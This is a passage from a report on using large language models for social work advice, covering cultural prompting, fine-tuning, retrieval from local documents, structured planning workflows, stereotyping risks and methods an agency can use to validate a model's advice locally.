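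New workers can also gain from a chatbot because they are inexperienced. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that a well-tested chatbot can make caseworkers' guidance on benefits more accurate, particularly for newer staff. This fits with the mammogram results. Suppose a new worker would be right half the time on her own and follows the tool instead. Her accuracy rises where the tool is right more than half the time and falls where it is right less often. A tool that does well on general questions but badly on her district's services or her clients' expectations will therefore help her with the former and mislead her about the latter, and she is the person in the office least able to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

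Checking also takes time. The peer specialist had to try two web addresses, search for the street address and dial the number to find out that the housing authority's details were wrong. That was one referral, and a plan may contain six. Peer specialists and many social workers carry high caseloads, and a worker who turned to an LLM to save time is unlikely to spend all the time saved on checking. None of these practitioner studies measured whether workers accept more poor advice when they are busy, so that remains a reasonable guess.

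Finally, a worker may have nobody to ask. Child welfare staff usually settle ambiguous questions by talking to colleagues and supervisors, as the Canadian researchers did when they could not agree on a note. But self-employed social workers, who were numerous in the Texas survey, may pay for supervision once or twice a month. Between sessions, the model's reply might be the only second opinion they get. It is a poor substitute for a local colleague, who would know that the parenting course has closed.

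### Whether clients expose a bad plan

Some practitioners in the Southeast Asian focus groups feared that colleagues would come to rely on the tool, especially new ones who had not yet learned to plan a case themselves. *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice*, from the English regulator Social Work England, also warns that over-reliance could deplete social workers' skills. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education*, published in January 2026, found that educators in England were concerned about students' critical thinking. These are fears about the future, and neither document measured a loss of skill.

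Other practitioners in the focus groups disagreed, saying that a worker still has to sit down with the client, and that a plan she has not thought through will fail in that meeting. One said that when this happens, "it's just a mess". A social worker who proposes a family workshop to someone who dislikes outside help will probably see the client react badly, whereas a radiologist can file a wrong rating without hearing from the patient.

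How well this works depends on the error. The worker would probably notice within a meeting or two that the workshop was unsuitable or that the therapy asked too much of the client. She would discover the missing parenting course when she tried to book it. These errors waste time and lose some of the client's trust, but she can correct them.

The omitted risk of violence is different because the meeting may go smoothly without it. A woman who lives with a violent man may not mention the violence, particularly if he is in the room, and a plan that never raises the subject gives her no opportunity to. Clients also withhold information for other reasons. One peer specialist in New Jersey said that people often hide criminal convictions when asked for details that affect their eligibility for help. A plan based on what they did disclose can seem sensible to both client and practitioner.

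Clients also differ in how free they are to object. Someone who sees a private therapist can say that the advice does not suit her or find another therapist, but a mother whose children the agency might remove has good reason to agree to whatever the worker proposes. If family members expect to defer to officials, the carer's father and brothers may nod politely at a plan they do not intend to follow. The worker would then think they had agreed, though a colleague from the same community would recognise that they had refused.

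Even when clients do react, a new worker may misunderstand why. Peer specialists warned that service users tend to blame the person who passes on bad advice, and that some stop engaging when the advice ignores their situation. If the carer misses her next two appointments, her worker might conclude that she was not ready for help. Unless the worker suspects the plan, she won't find out that the carer stayed away because she was told to set limits on her father.

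## Adapting the advice to local practice

An agency can try to improve the fit of a model's advice before any worker reads it. It can name the client's country or culture in the prompt, use a model trained on local text, make the model answer from local documents, or lead it through a fixed series of planning steps. These methods correct different faults. If the prompt only names the country, the model may still recommend a parenting course that has closed. An accurate service directory can prevent that error, but even a perfect one would not show whether a carer's brothers would come to a family meeting.

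### Naming the country

Cultural prompting takes almost no effort. The worker or the software supplier adds an instruction such as "Answer for a social worker in India". This shifts the reply towards whatever is associated with India in the model's training text, without changing the model.

In their December 2025 study, Luther and Brown measured this shift. They had eight models answer the same 24-question survey again, this time as people from each of six countries, and compared the answers with the real national scores. For seven of the eight models, the total distance over the six countries fell. DeepSeek-V3.1's total went from 1,037 points to 792, a fall of 24%. The effect depended heavily on the country:

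| Country named in the prompt | Change in the eight models' total distance from its real scores |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

When prompted to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the real American scores than to the real French ones. GPT-5's answers were 159 points from the French scores and 75 from the American ones. The models may have learned a general picture of Western people that is mostly American.

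Naming China cut DeepSeek-V3's distance from 314 points to 189, which still left a gap of more than 30 points on each of the survey's six dimensions. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five cases out of six. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied their answers most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think these two models varied them too much.

Newer models responded better in the September 2026 values test. But both studies scored survey answers, so neither shows that the exhausted carer would get a better plan.

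### Describing more than a nationality

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give better support when given more than the name of a culture. Its dataset, CultureCare, contains 462 Reddit posts by distressed people from Arabic, Chinese, German or Jewish backgrounds. People from each writer's culture marked the phrases that had cultural meaning, such as a remark that a broken engagement is a major embarrassment in the writer's community.

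Three small open models wrote replies under five sets of instructions. In the plainest, the model simply acted as a Reddit user. In the others it played someone from the writer's culture, followed guidelines taken from a checklist of cross-cultural counselling skills, received the marked phrases, or did all three. Another model then scored the replies from 1 to 5. Averaging over the three models gives these scores:

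| Added to the instructions | Cultural awareness | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Playing someone from the culture | 3.46 | 4.21 |
| Counselling guidelines | 3.49 | 4.54 |
| Marked phrases | 3.46 | 4.50 |
| All three | 3.82 | 4.45 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play alone is not enough. Their automatic scores only partly support this, because role-play improved cultural awareness as much as the marked phrases did. The human ratings, from two people in each culture who compared the replies, are better evidence. For all 12 pairings of model and culture, the instructions they ranked highest for cultural awareness included the marked phrases.

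Adaptation to German culture worked least well. The combined instructions raised one model's score for cultural awareness a good deal, left another's almost unchanged and slightly lowered the third's. These results and those for France suggest that cultural prompting can fail for European countries too.

Two psychologists also read 200 replies. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies caused no new distress, compared with 28% of those from Reddit users. However, anonymous commenters are a low standard, and nobody compared the models with a trained counsellor. The psychologists thought that 88% of the models' replies could help teach students cross-cultural therapy, about half of them after minor changes. That fits the view of the Southeast Asian practitioners who saw a use for drafts in supervision.

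A social worker can do what the people who marked the posts did and tell the model that the carer fears what the neighbours will think and that an uncle's opinion matters in the family, rather than only that the family is Chinese. But she has to notice these things first, and a new worker may not. The test with Reddit posts also covered only single replies to people in distress, and did not require the model to get a law right or find a service.

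A detailed prompt can also help an agency adapt its standard written material. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques*, started with two Swedish self-help texts, one on facing feared situations and one on noticing automatic thoughts. In June 2025 an AI system and a psychologist with a Syrian background each translated both texts into Arabic and adapted them. They followed the same framework, covering eight aspects of a text, including its metaphors, goals and context. 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees, nearly all in Sweden, Denmark or Germany, then each rated two texts without knowing who had adapted them.

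On a scale of cultural relevance from 5 to 25, the AI texts averaged 18.5 in the first round of ratings and the psychologist's averaged 16.4, a statistically significant difference. In the second round, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The texts did not differ significantly in acceptability in either round.

The psychologist needed four and a half hours, so an agency with dozens of leaflets could save a lot of time by using an LLM. But another psychologist might have written better texts, and only one was tested. The raters were not patients, and about a third of them were second-generation immigrants. The result supports using an LLM to draft a leaflet about carers' stress for Arabic-speaking families and having a reader from the community check it. It provides little evidence about case plans, because a plan has to suit a particular family.

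A language model can also stop following its instructions as a conversation goes on. Demetry and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers told ChatGPT to act as a multicultural therapist, but it drifted back to its usual style, validating what people said without showing much understanding of it. A worker who names the country at the start of a long conversation should therefore check that later answers still take it into account.

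### Training a model on local text

A developer can build the local material into the model itself by training a new model mainly on text from one country. Fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of examples, is cheaper. Both methods change the model's internal settings, so the local material influences every later answer, even if the worker never mentions the country.

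Luther and Brown cite national models from Sweden and Japan and call their results limited. Training a model is also expensive, and an agency whose clients come from many places might need several. A locally built model is not necessarily better at local work, since the Chinese models had no advantage on applied social work questions. The greatest difficulty is finding suitable training text, because case records and supervisors' comments, which would be the most useful examples, are rarely available.

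*An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African project to build a mental health chatbot that reflects Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's well-being depends on ties to other people. The researchers found no large collection of African counselling conversations, so they started with about 31,000 synthetic therapy sessions. They kept the parts that used two techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy and cut them into 5,711 short exchanges between counsellor and client.

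An older OpenAI model then rewrote the counsellor's side in five steps. It added Ubuntu ideas, simplified the English, replaced clinical words such as "depression" with everyday descriptions, and added Bible verses and then African proverbs from a list of 100. Instead of asking what evidence a client had for a gloomy thought, the counsellor might now ask how the client's family would see the situation. Forane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the rewritten conversations.

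They acknowledge that the procedure is weakened because the model doing the rewriting learned about Ubuntu from largely Western text. Their account also contains a slip. They define Ubuntu by connectedness, competency and consciousness, but when they describe the rewriting, they list control, commitment and challenge, which they attribute to therapy and resilience models. They do not explain the difference.

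Three psychologists at South African universities rated samples of the rewritten exchanges on a scale up to 5. The first three steps together averaged 3.82 and the proverbs 3.86. The Bible verses scored much lower. The researchers entered nine case studies that they had written with the psychologists, and no clients tried the chatbot.

The conversations show that the older style persisted after fine-tuning. In one, a client who fears being cast out by their family wants to take up music, which the family does not respect. The chatbot replies that it is important to "do things that make you happy and feel good", even if others want something else. It later supports the client's idea of confiding in an older sister, which fits Ubuntu better. A social work agency should therefore find out where a "local" model's training examples came from before relying on the label.

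### Answering from local documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives an unmodified model access to documents that the agency chooses, such as statutes, its own procedures and a directory of services. When a worker asks a question, the system searches these documents for relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. A good system also cites each passage so that the worker can check it.

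Perron, who worked on the examination studies in both countries, helped build an early RAG system for social work. Companies now sell tools for similar purposes. Deloitte's *Transforming social work with AI* describes a platform that the consultancy developed with a provincial children's ministry to help social workers find guidance in regulations and policy documents, though this is Deloitte's account of its own product.

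*Retrieval Challenges in Low-Resource Public Service Information* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) describes an assistant built to search a directory of more than 800 Kansas food pantries, which give out free groceries. The assistant turns each directory entry and each question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then gives a language model the entries whose lists are closest to the question's.

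The results in February were poor, with Llama 3.1 answering 46% of 50 simulated questions correctly and GPT-3.5 Turbo 52%. Both models are old, but the search caused much of the problem. It often returned pantries from the wrong county, because entries for places 200 miles apart can have very similar wording. Both models failed the only question that gave no usable location. Of the other types, they did worst on questions that combined a place with an identity-document rule, which clients who have lost their papers need answered correctly. Llama 3.1 got 15% of these right and GPT-3.5 Turbo 30%.

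By August the same team had a better design. Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026), in *TRACE*, follow the request "Show me pantries in Sedgwick County that need ID" through it:

1. The system splits the request into a condition that must match exactly, the county, and one that it has to look for in free text, the need for ID.
2. It looks up the county in a graph, a structure that links each pantry to its location, and takes a few pantries from there.
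3. It reads their eligibility notes and keeps those that mention ID. If none do, it fetches the next few.
4. The model writes its reply from the entries that remain.

Suppose a pantry's entry reads "Open Tuesdays 1–4 pm. Photo ID required." The worker would get an answer saying that the pantry is open on Tuesday afternoons and requires photo ID, with a link to the entry and the date it was last updated. If the request doesn't name a place, the system prompts the worker for one without assuming one.

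Hasan and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 synthetic requests, first with plain text search and then with a graph of locations and opening hours:

| | Requests met in full, text search | Requests met in full, graph | Replies naming a pantry outside the directory, text search | Replies naming a pantry outside the directory, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 98% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Smallest model | 52% | 78% | 18.1% | 5.4% |
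| Average of all 16 | 64% | 88% | 10.5% | 2.1% |

The smallest model met more requests with the better search than GPT-5.5 did with the worse one. An agency with a limited budget may therefore gain more from organizing its directory than from paying for a stronger model.

These figures depend on the directory being correct. If the invented pantry moved to Thursdays last month and nobody changed the entry, the system will send the client there on Tuesday and the test will count the answer as right. A worker is also more likely to trust an answer that cites a source, and the citation helps only if she checks the entry's date or telephones first. Hasan and colleagues note that online pantry directories are often updated infrequently, and the same is probably true of many lists of parenting courses and home helps.

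A missing document causes a different error. Suppose that Zhou, whose client Li is hiding his HIV status from his wife, works in Yunnan, and that his agency has loaded only China's national regulations. The system could quote Article 39 accurately and tell Zhou that nobody may inform the wife without Li's consent, missing Yunnan's exception for medical institutions. The answer would look right because every sentence would have a genuine source. The system also needs to keep old versions of a law separate from the current one. In the test on German statutes, ChatGPT-5.1 did far better once the system supplied the version in force on the relevant date.

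Even when the right document is available, a search may not find it. Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, wrote 25 questions about American benefits twice, once in official language and once as a client might ask. One of the plain versions was "my heat is about to get shut off", while the rule that answers it uses the name Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program. A standard word-matching search returned the right rule in its first five results for all 25 official questions but only 11 of the plain ones. Adding a small glossary that translates everyday terms into official ones raised the 11 to 20. This gain is probably overstated, because the glossary and the plain questions came from the same process.

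Sapru tested only searches that match words. A search by meaning should do better, though how much better is unknown. A social worker knows more official terms than most of her clients. But if she trained abroad, she may use another country's terms, which could differ from the wording of the local rule as much as "heat shut off" does.

RAG is the most promising of these methods for questions about law and services, because the answers are already written down. It is less useful for cultural expectations. An agency can load its manual for task-centred work, but is unlikely to have a document that explains how the carer's father will feel when a stranger comes to wash him.

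### A fixed sequence of questions

A worker who asks for a whole plan in one prompt may get a fluent answer to a case that she has half described. *MedSWFlow*, the Shanghai workflow from June 2026 for hospital social work, makes her describe it properly first. She enters the facts under five headings, or pastes in her notes and lets the software sort them:

- the client's background and medical condition
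- the family and social situation
- emotional and relationship problems
- resources and institutional limits
- who referred the client, and what they asked for

The software checks for gaps and vague statements. It then sends one prompt for each of the six planning stages to a model the worker chooses, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Each stage has its own rules. For example, the assessment must not include proposed interventions, the problem analysis must focus on one or two priorities, and the intervention plan must state who will do what, for whom and when. The output is a draft assessment form and a draft service plan.

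The most useful rule requires the model to mark anything it has not been given as unknown or in need of assessment, and not to invent relatives' resources, the client's wishes, local services or permission from an institution. Had the Southeast Asian tool followed this rule, it might have noted that somebody needed to check whether a parenting workshop was available. The Shanghai team warns, though, that a model may produce unsupported content despite the instruction.

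One of the team's examples is a 92-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who is recovering slowly from surgery and whose discharge is more than four weeks late. Her husband and two sons live abroad and mainly send money. A daughter in Shanghai deals with the hospital but will not take on all the care because of old family tensions and the burden.

The draft plan has two parts. In one, the social worker talks with the woman about where she wants to live, what matters to her in her care and how much help she would accept. In the other, the woman, her daughter, the social worker and a possible care home meet to agree on the limits of the daughter's role, who pays, who monitors the arrangement and the conditions under which the home would accept the woman. The worker must still find out whether a bed is free, whether the woman qualifies, what it costs, whether she can decide for herself and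 whether the family consents.

This is far more usable than advice to "improve family communication". However, a supervisor might notice that the husband and sons are not on the list for the meeting, even though they provide most of the money and the meeting is supposed to settle financial responsibilities. They could join by video call. Because each stage builds on the earlier ones, an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong priority problem, can carry through to the end of a plan that still looks orderly.

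Chinese researchers developed the workflow and its cases are Chinese, but its stages are based on international frameworks. The assessment follows the World Health Organization's classification of functioning and disability. Problem analysis uses COM-B, a model of behaviour change in which people act when they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. A worker who applies COM-B to the daughter looks for what stops her from providing care. The worker could record the family's sense of duty under opportunity or motivation, but the framework does not cover whether it is fair that the care falls to her while her brothers send money. Using these frameworks is not a mistake, because imported theory is part of Chinese social work, as the question about Xiaomei and empowerment showed. But a tool built in Shanghai can still carry assumptions from elsewhere.

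*MedSWFlow* also lacks a directory of Shanghai's care homes and the hospital's own procedures. Its developers want to connect it to such sources, which would add RAG. They present the cases as illustrations, and no study has measured whether the plans save time or help clients. The same team, led by Yajun Song, has had expert medical social workers evaluate the workflow's plans. The team had submitted that study for publication when the workflow appeared, and the ratings do not seem to be public yet. The developers say the findings reinforce the need for human review but do not establish that the workflow is effective in practice.

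### When adaptation produces a stereotype

Adaptation can also go too far, when a model treats the client as a typical member of her culture. Some of Luther and Brown's models exaggerated national traits in this way. When they answered as Japanese people, their answers showed so little interest in free time that their scores fell below Japan's real ones. When they answered as Indian or Chinese people, their answers showed so much national pride that the results moved away from the survey data. A model with the same habit might not suggest a home help to a Chinese carer, on the assumption that she would never accept one, even though she was hoping for free mornings.

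The Bible verses in the Ubuntu project are a clearer case. Most South Africans are Christian according to the census, so Forane and colleagues reasoned that a client probably would be too. They had verses added to about 70% of the exchanges that a model classified as ones where scripture would help, and they instructed the finished chatbot to assume, where appropriate, that the user was Christian. The client who wanted to take up music had not mentioned religion, but the chatbot closed with a passage from the Book of Proverbs.

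The psychologists rated this step 2.36, well below the others. One said they would generally keep religious remarks out of psychological practice. Forane and colleagues partly attribute the low rating to a Western preference for secular care, but this is not very convincing because all three psychologists work in South Africa and two have a grounding in African psychology. They also make a sounder recommendation, which is to keep communal values and respectful language for everyone and let users switch on religious content if they want it.

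The census argument also does not account for who asks for help. Common themes among the Arabic posts in CultureCare included relatives blaming the writer's distress on not praying enough, and families rejecting a gay son or daughter. These people belong to the culture and suffer from some of its expectations. A model that adapted its advice to the majority's values could repeat what their families had already told them. Social workers meet many such clients, because people often come to an agency after family and community have failed them.

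Ordinary details in a case description can introduce stereotypes even without a cultural prompt. Bai (2025) found that nursing care plans written by LLMs varied systematically with patients' social background. Experts rated the plans for urban patients as more complete and easier to apply, but slightly less safe. Details that a social worker adds to make the advice fit better may therefore also lead the model to stereotype. Without them, the model would return to its default assumptions, so she needs to check how it has used them.

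Demetry and colleagues argue that AI tools should aim for cultural sensitivity rather than cultural specificity, partly because politics and religion divide people who share a language. In a case plan, this could mean using cultural knowledge to list questions for the worker to ask, instead of stating that the carer's family will want a meeting. The worker would ask whether the daughter wants her brothers involved, whose opinion counts, and whether she would mind the neighbours seeing a home help arrive. The Shanghai workflow's rule about unknown facts already covers the client's preferences, and an agency could extend it to family expectations.

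## Testing the advice locally before use

An agency that has adapted a model still has to check whether the model's advice is good enough for local clients. Local validation means testing the model with cases, laws and reviewers from the place where workers will use it. Before scoring any answers, the agency has to choose a reference standard, which defines what counts as a right answer.

### Four possible standards

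Checking advice against an examination key is easiest, because every question already has an official answer. But the key covers only what the examiners thought to ask, and reviewers in the United States and China have doubted some official answers. The law is a firmer standard, but it leaves many questions of method open. Clients can say whether they could accept a plan, but a carer who has never heard of respite care will not notice that the plan leaves it out.

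A panel of experts can judge a whole plan, but its members may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor consistency.

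Interviews explained much of the disagreement. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's cultural context. The third was the strictest overall. This psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on whether they made the limits of an AI clear, because few reminded users that they were talking to a machine. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on this quality, the third nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 represents neither opinion.

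Three people are too few to show how a whole profession divides, but an agency should expect similar disagreement and keep each reviewer's scores and reasons. Narrower questions may also help reviewers agree. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a detailed checklist for judging conversations between models and simulated patients in distress. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time, but only 65.7% of the time when grading how serious a suicide risk was. The 89.4% is partly due to easy items that nearly every model passed, and it can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' correlations. Still, reviewers will probably agree more often on whether a plan includes a question about violence at home than on how to rate the plan's safety from 1 to 5.

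### When a family's expectations breach a client's rights

Suppose a 19-year-old student in England tells a social worker that her parents have chosen a husband for her and she is afraid to refuse. The government's *Multi-agency statutory guidance for dealing with forced marriage and multi-agency practice guidelines* (April 2023 version) distinguishes between arranged and forced marriages of adults. Families take the lead in an arranged marriage, but the couple decide whether to marry. A marriage is forced when at least one of them does not consent and faces coercion, which can be emotional or financial as well as physical.

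If the student is being forced, agencies should not start, encourage or assist family counselling or mediation. The guidance warns that families have murdered relatives during mediation. It also rules out family group conferences for young people at risk. A family meeting that might suit the exhausted carer could put the student in danger, even if reviewers who value family harmony rated it highly. Public bodies in England and Wales must take the guidance into account and need clear reasons to depart from it, so a reviewer's preference cannot override it.

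A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat every arranged marriage as forced, which would be unfair to adults who have agreed to one. A test needs to include both a forced marriage and an arranged marriage that both adults have agreed to.

Following a national norm can also fail a client without breaching anyone's rights. Suppose most local families accept a home help, so the agency lists that in its answer key as the right advice for an exhausted carer. But this carer looks after her father, who came to the country as an adult and since his stroke can speak only his first language. He cannot tell a helper who doesn't speak it where it hurts or that he needs the toilet.

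Reviewers from the same country may miss advice that doesn't fit a client's culture. For *The Influence of Cultural Beliefs on Social Work Intervention in Mental Health*, Blight (2021) interviewed 15 social workers in South Africa, which has roughly 30 cultural groups. Blight concluded that social workers may lack a clear understanding of culture, and that heavy caseloads make it harder to consider clients' beliefs.

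### Universal principles or local authority

One view is that professional principles should decide such cases everywhere, because a client's claim to safety and to a say in her own life should not depend on how many of her neighbours support it. Reviewers can also miss a fault that matches local custom. If they share the preference for sons that appeared in some models' answers to the Chinese examination, they will not mark it as an error. On this view, every country should use the same core items, and local reviewers should not be able to waive them.

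The case for local authority starts with how much general principles leave undecided. A worker who accepts self-determination must still choose whether to rehearse a difficult conversation with the carer or invite her brothers, and outside reviewers will judge that choice by their own customs. They might count setting limits as self-determination and caring for a father as a lack of it, although the daughter may have chosen to care for him. Midgley's complaint about professional imperialism applies to tests as much as to textbooks. On this view, local workers and clients should write the criteria. A plan that suits Nairobi would then earn full marks even if a London panel disliked it, and nobody could rank countries by their scores.

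The two views are easier to combine in a test than in theory. The agency can require every answer to comply with legal duties and respect the client's basic rights, then have local reviewers judge how well the remaining plans suit the family. Universal principles then take priority where the possible harm is gravest. This is reasonable because passing a dangerous plan can lead to a client's death, which is far worse than the inconvenience to the agency of rejecting a harmless one.

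Local testing does not resolve cases in which the law conflicts with professional ethics. The best answer in such a case would state the legal duty, explain the ethical objection and send the worker to a supervisor, so the scoring sheet needs a way to reward that. A tool should neither simply tell the worker to break the law nor leave out the conflict.

### Predicting what happens next

A test can also compare answers with what actually happened. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 anonymised referrals (reports of concern about a child) from one English local authority in 2020. Three of the referrals had led to no further action and nine to an assessment.

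The researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 that it was an experienced child protection social worker in England. For each referral, it gave probabilities for what the authority would do in response and which plan, if any, the child would have within 12 weeks. Both questions had four possible outcomes. It then answered three yes-or-no questions written for that referral, such as whether the police would arrest the father. The social workers had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

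The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score. For each question, they subtracted the stated probability of each possible outcome from 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, then squared the differences and added them up. The final score is the average over all questions and runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

In the paper's example, a respondent gives 12% to no further action, 60% to an assessment, 2% to emergency removal and 26% to something else. An assessment follows. By the formula in the paper, the score is:

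(0.12 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² + (0.02 − 0)² + (0.26 − 0)² = 0.24

The paper gives 0.32 because its example combines the three outcomes that did not happen into a single 40%. It does not explain the difference, so it is unclear which method produced the results. The method matters for judging them because it affects the score that guessing would get. Wilkins and Benett quote 0.50 as that score, which is right for yes-or-no questions. Under the printed formula, however, giving 25% to each of four outcomes scores 0.75. With two such questions and three yes-or-no questions per referral, guessing would average 0.60.

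ChatGPT's average score was 0.42 and the social workers' was 0.49, where lower is better. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 15 (p = 0.065), so the result does not establish that ChatGPT was better. The paper reports that ChatGPT beat the average worker on 11 referrals, but the printed scores show ten wins, one tie and one loss. The best social worker scored 0.22 and the worst 1.55.

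ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and the researchers asked it each question only once. A more lasting problem is that many questions were about what the authority would do, such as whether it would call a strategy meeting, where agencies discuss a child who may be at risk. A model can do well on these by predicting the authority's habits, including bad ones. If an authority took some families' children into care too readily, a model that predicted this would score better than one that predicted fair treatment. The test therefore measures knowledge of local practice more than the quality of advice. Wilkins and Benett cite a review that treats accuracy as one of five standards for social work decisions, alongside consistency, outcomes for clients, professional values and fairness between groups.

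An agency can use the same score to test the model's predictions about facts that a plan depends on, such as whether the carer's brothers will attend a meeting. If the model's estimate is 80% and they come, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If they stay away, it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Over several dozen cases, the agency could see whether the model is overconfident about what families will do, and whether its predictions are worse for some communities than others.

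### Changing one detail of a case

In a paired test, researchers give a model two descriptions of a client that differ in a single detail and compare the answers. *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?* (Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph, 2024) used short stories about people from Greece, where the suicide rate is low, and South Korea, where it is high. ChatGPT-4 rated the South Korean characters as more likely to make a severe attempt and to die from a suicidal act, but not as more likely to think about suicide or attempt it. It also rated men at higher risk than women on all four measures, unlike ChatGPT-3.5.

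Levkovich and colleagues interpret the difference between countries as cultural sensitivity. National rates give the difference some basis, but they are weak evidence about one person. A worker who relied on the ratings might respond less urgently to a Greek client who described the same distress. A paired test can show that the advice changes, but reviewers have to judge whether the change is justified. They should decide which changes would be justified before they see the answers, or they may invent reasons for whatever the model did.

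Bai's nursing study, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025), shows the method on full care plans. Every plan was for the same case, in which a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after failed attempts to insert a drip. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence, which gave 96 profiles. In August 2025 GPT-4 wrote 100 plans for each profile, or 9,600 in all. The repetition matters because a model's answers to the same question vary.

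About 73% of the plans recommended family support. After adjustment for the other characteristics, this advice was 1.62 times as likely for elderly patients as for the reference age group, 1.23 times as likely for rural patients as for urban ones, and 1.10 times as likely for less educated patients. Some of this may be sensible, since elderly rural patients may need more help from relatives, but the patient's problem was a badly placed needle. A social work model with the same pattern might assign more care to carers in villages than to those in cities, regardless of how much they could manage.

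Two senior nurses then rated 500 of the plans, which averaged 4.47 out of 5. Plans for women scored 0.34 points lower on safety than plans for men, a gap that the overall average did not show. Unlike the psychiatrists, the nurses agreed closely with each other, but they came from the same hospital department, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training. The study did not vary ethnicity or culture.

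The language of the question can be the detail that changes. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave two models a friend's remark about having no energy and being unable to concentrate. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to recommend a therapist:

| Model (July 2025) | Message in English | Message in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
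| ChatGPT-4o | 81 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 46 |

Setting the scene in the United States instead of China raised DeepSeek's average rating from 52 to 65 but had no significant effect on ChatGPT's. An agency whose staff write in two languages should therefore run its pairs in both. The ratings are crude, however. DeepSeek rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 attempts when the message was in Chinese.

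The method also works with real files. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) added a line to patients' profiles giving their ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and ran each version three times. In the main test, a clinician checked the output for 277 patients in three stages: whether the system detected a problem, identified the right one and proposed the right action. A social work agency could check in the same order whether a model detects violence in a file, identifies who is at risk and suggests a lawful response.

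Results for one model or task do not establish whether another is biased. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review from February 2025, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. Some found bias, while others found little or none. Locally developed models can also be biased. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status in three Chinese models.

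A good model should change its advice when it learns that a carer's father cannot speak to his home help, so testers should not always expect identical answers.

### Rating without knowing the author

For *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) spent about two and a half months preparing a version of ChatGPT for family therapy, using textbooks, session transcripts and the ethics code of an American therapists' association. A 24-year-old graduate student in Istanbul then talked with it for an hour about a problem in her relationship. The researchers did not tell their reviewers that they were rating an AI.

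The researchers removed two sentences that revealed the therapist was a chatbot, corrected typing errors and sent the transcript to 12 experienced family therapy supervisors in Türkiye. Only one identified the therapist as an AI, though another wondered whether the session was fictional. Most of the others thought the therapist was early in their career, with fewer than 500 hours of practice. The supervisors rated the chatbot's cultural competence at 3.85 out of 6. All 12 criticised its pace because it interpreted too quickly and left the client little room, and some thought it should have explored her cultural context further.

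The client gave the session 5 out of 5 and wanted longer answers. Her rating reflects how the session felt, while the supervisors were judging skill. Nobody measured whether her relationship with her partner improved. An agency should collect both kinds of judgement and keep them separate, because an average would hide the disagreement.

The supervisors read no transcript from a human therapist, so it is unclear how they would have scored a real beginner. A social work agency should fill this gap by mixing the model's plans with plans by its own staff, all in the same format.

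Using a model to score advice costs much less than paying reviewers, but its scores should first be checked against theirs. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, four models chose the same label as human experts for only 43–45% of 152 examples, compared with 84% for people. The AI judge in *K-Bench*, by contrast, matched the clinicians' agreed answer on 94.2% of items. That judge used a detailed checklist, and the researchers had checked it against clinicians' ratings of 151 conversations. An agency could let a model check whether a plan includes a review date, but should leave cultural fit to people until the agency has similar evidence for that task.

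### A validation plan for one agency

The proposed plan below draws on these studies, but none of them tested the whole sequence. It is for a hypothetical English agency that has 40 test cases and wants to use a model for advice on family cases.

About 30 of the cases should come from closed files, with identifying details removed. The agency can choose them by outcome, as Wilkins and Benett did with their referrals, so that the sample does not consist mainly of the most common kind. The sample should include long and complicated cases, which the model in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* handled worse. Staff should write the other ten to cover dangers too rare to appear in a small sample, such as forced marriage. Some cases should also have a second version that changes only the client's ethnicity, first language or migration history.

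Testers should give the model each case several times. If one answer in five contains a dangerous suggestion, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, while ten runs have about an 11% chance.

Reviewers then give each plan four separate scores, with a different standard for each:

| Score | Reference standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The steps of the intervention model that the agency uses | A supervisor trained in it |
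| Law | Statutes and guidance in force on the date of the case | A legal adviser |
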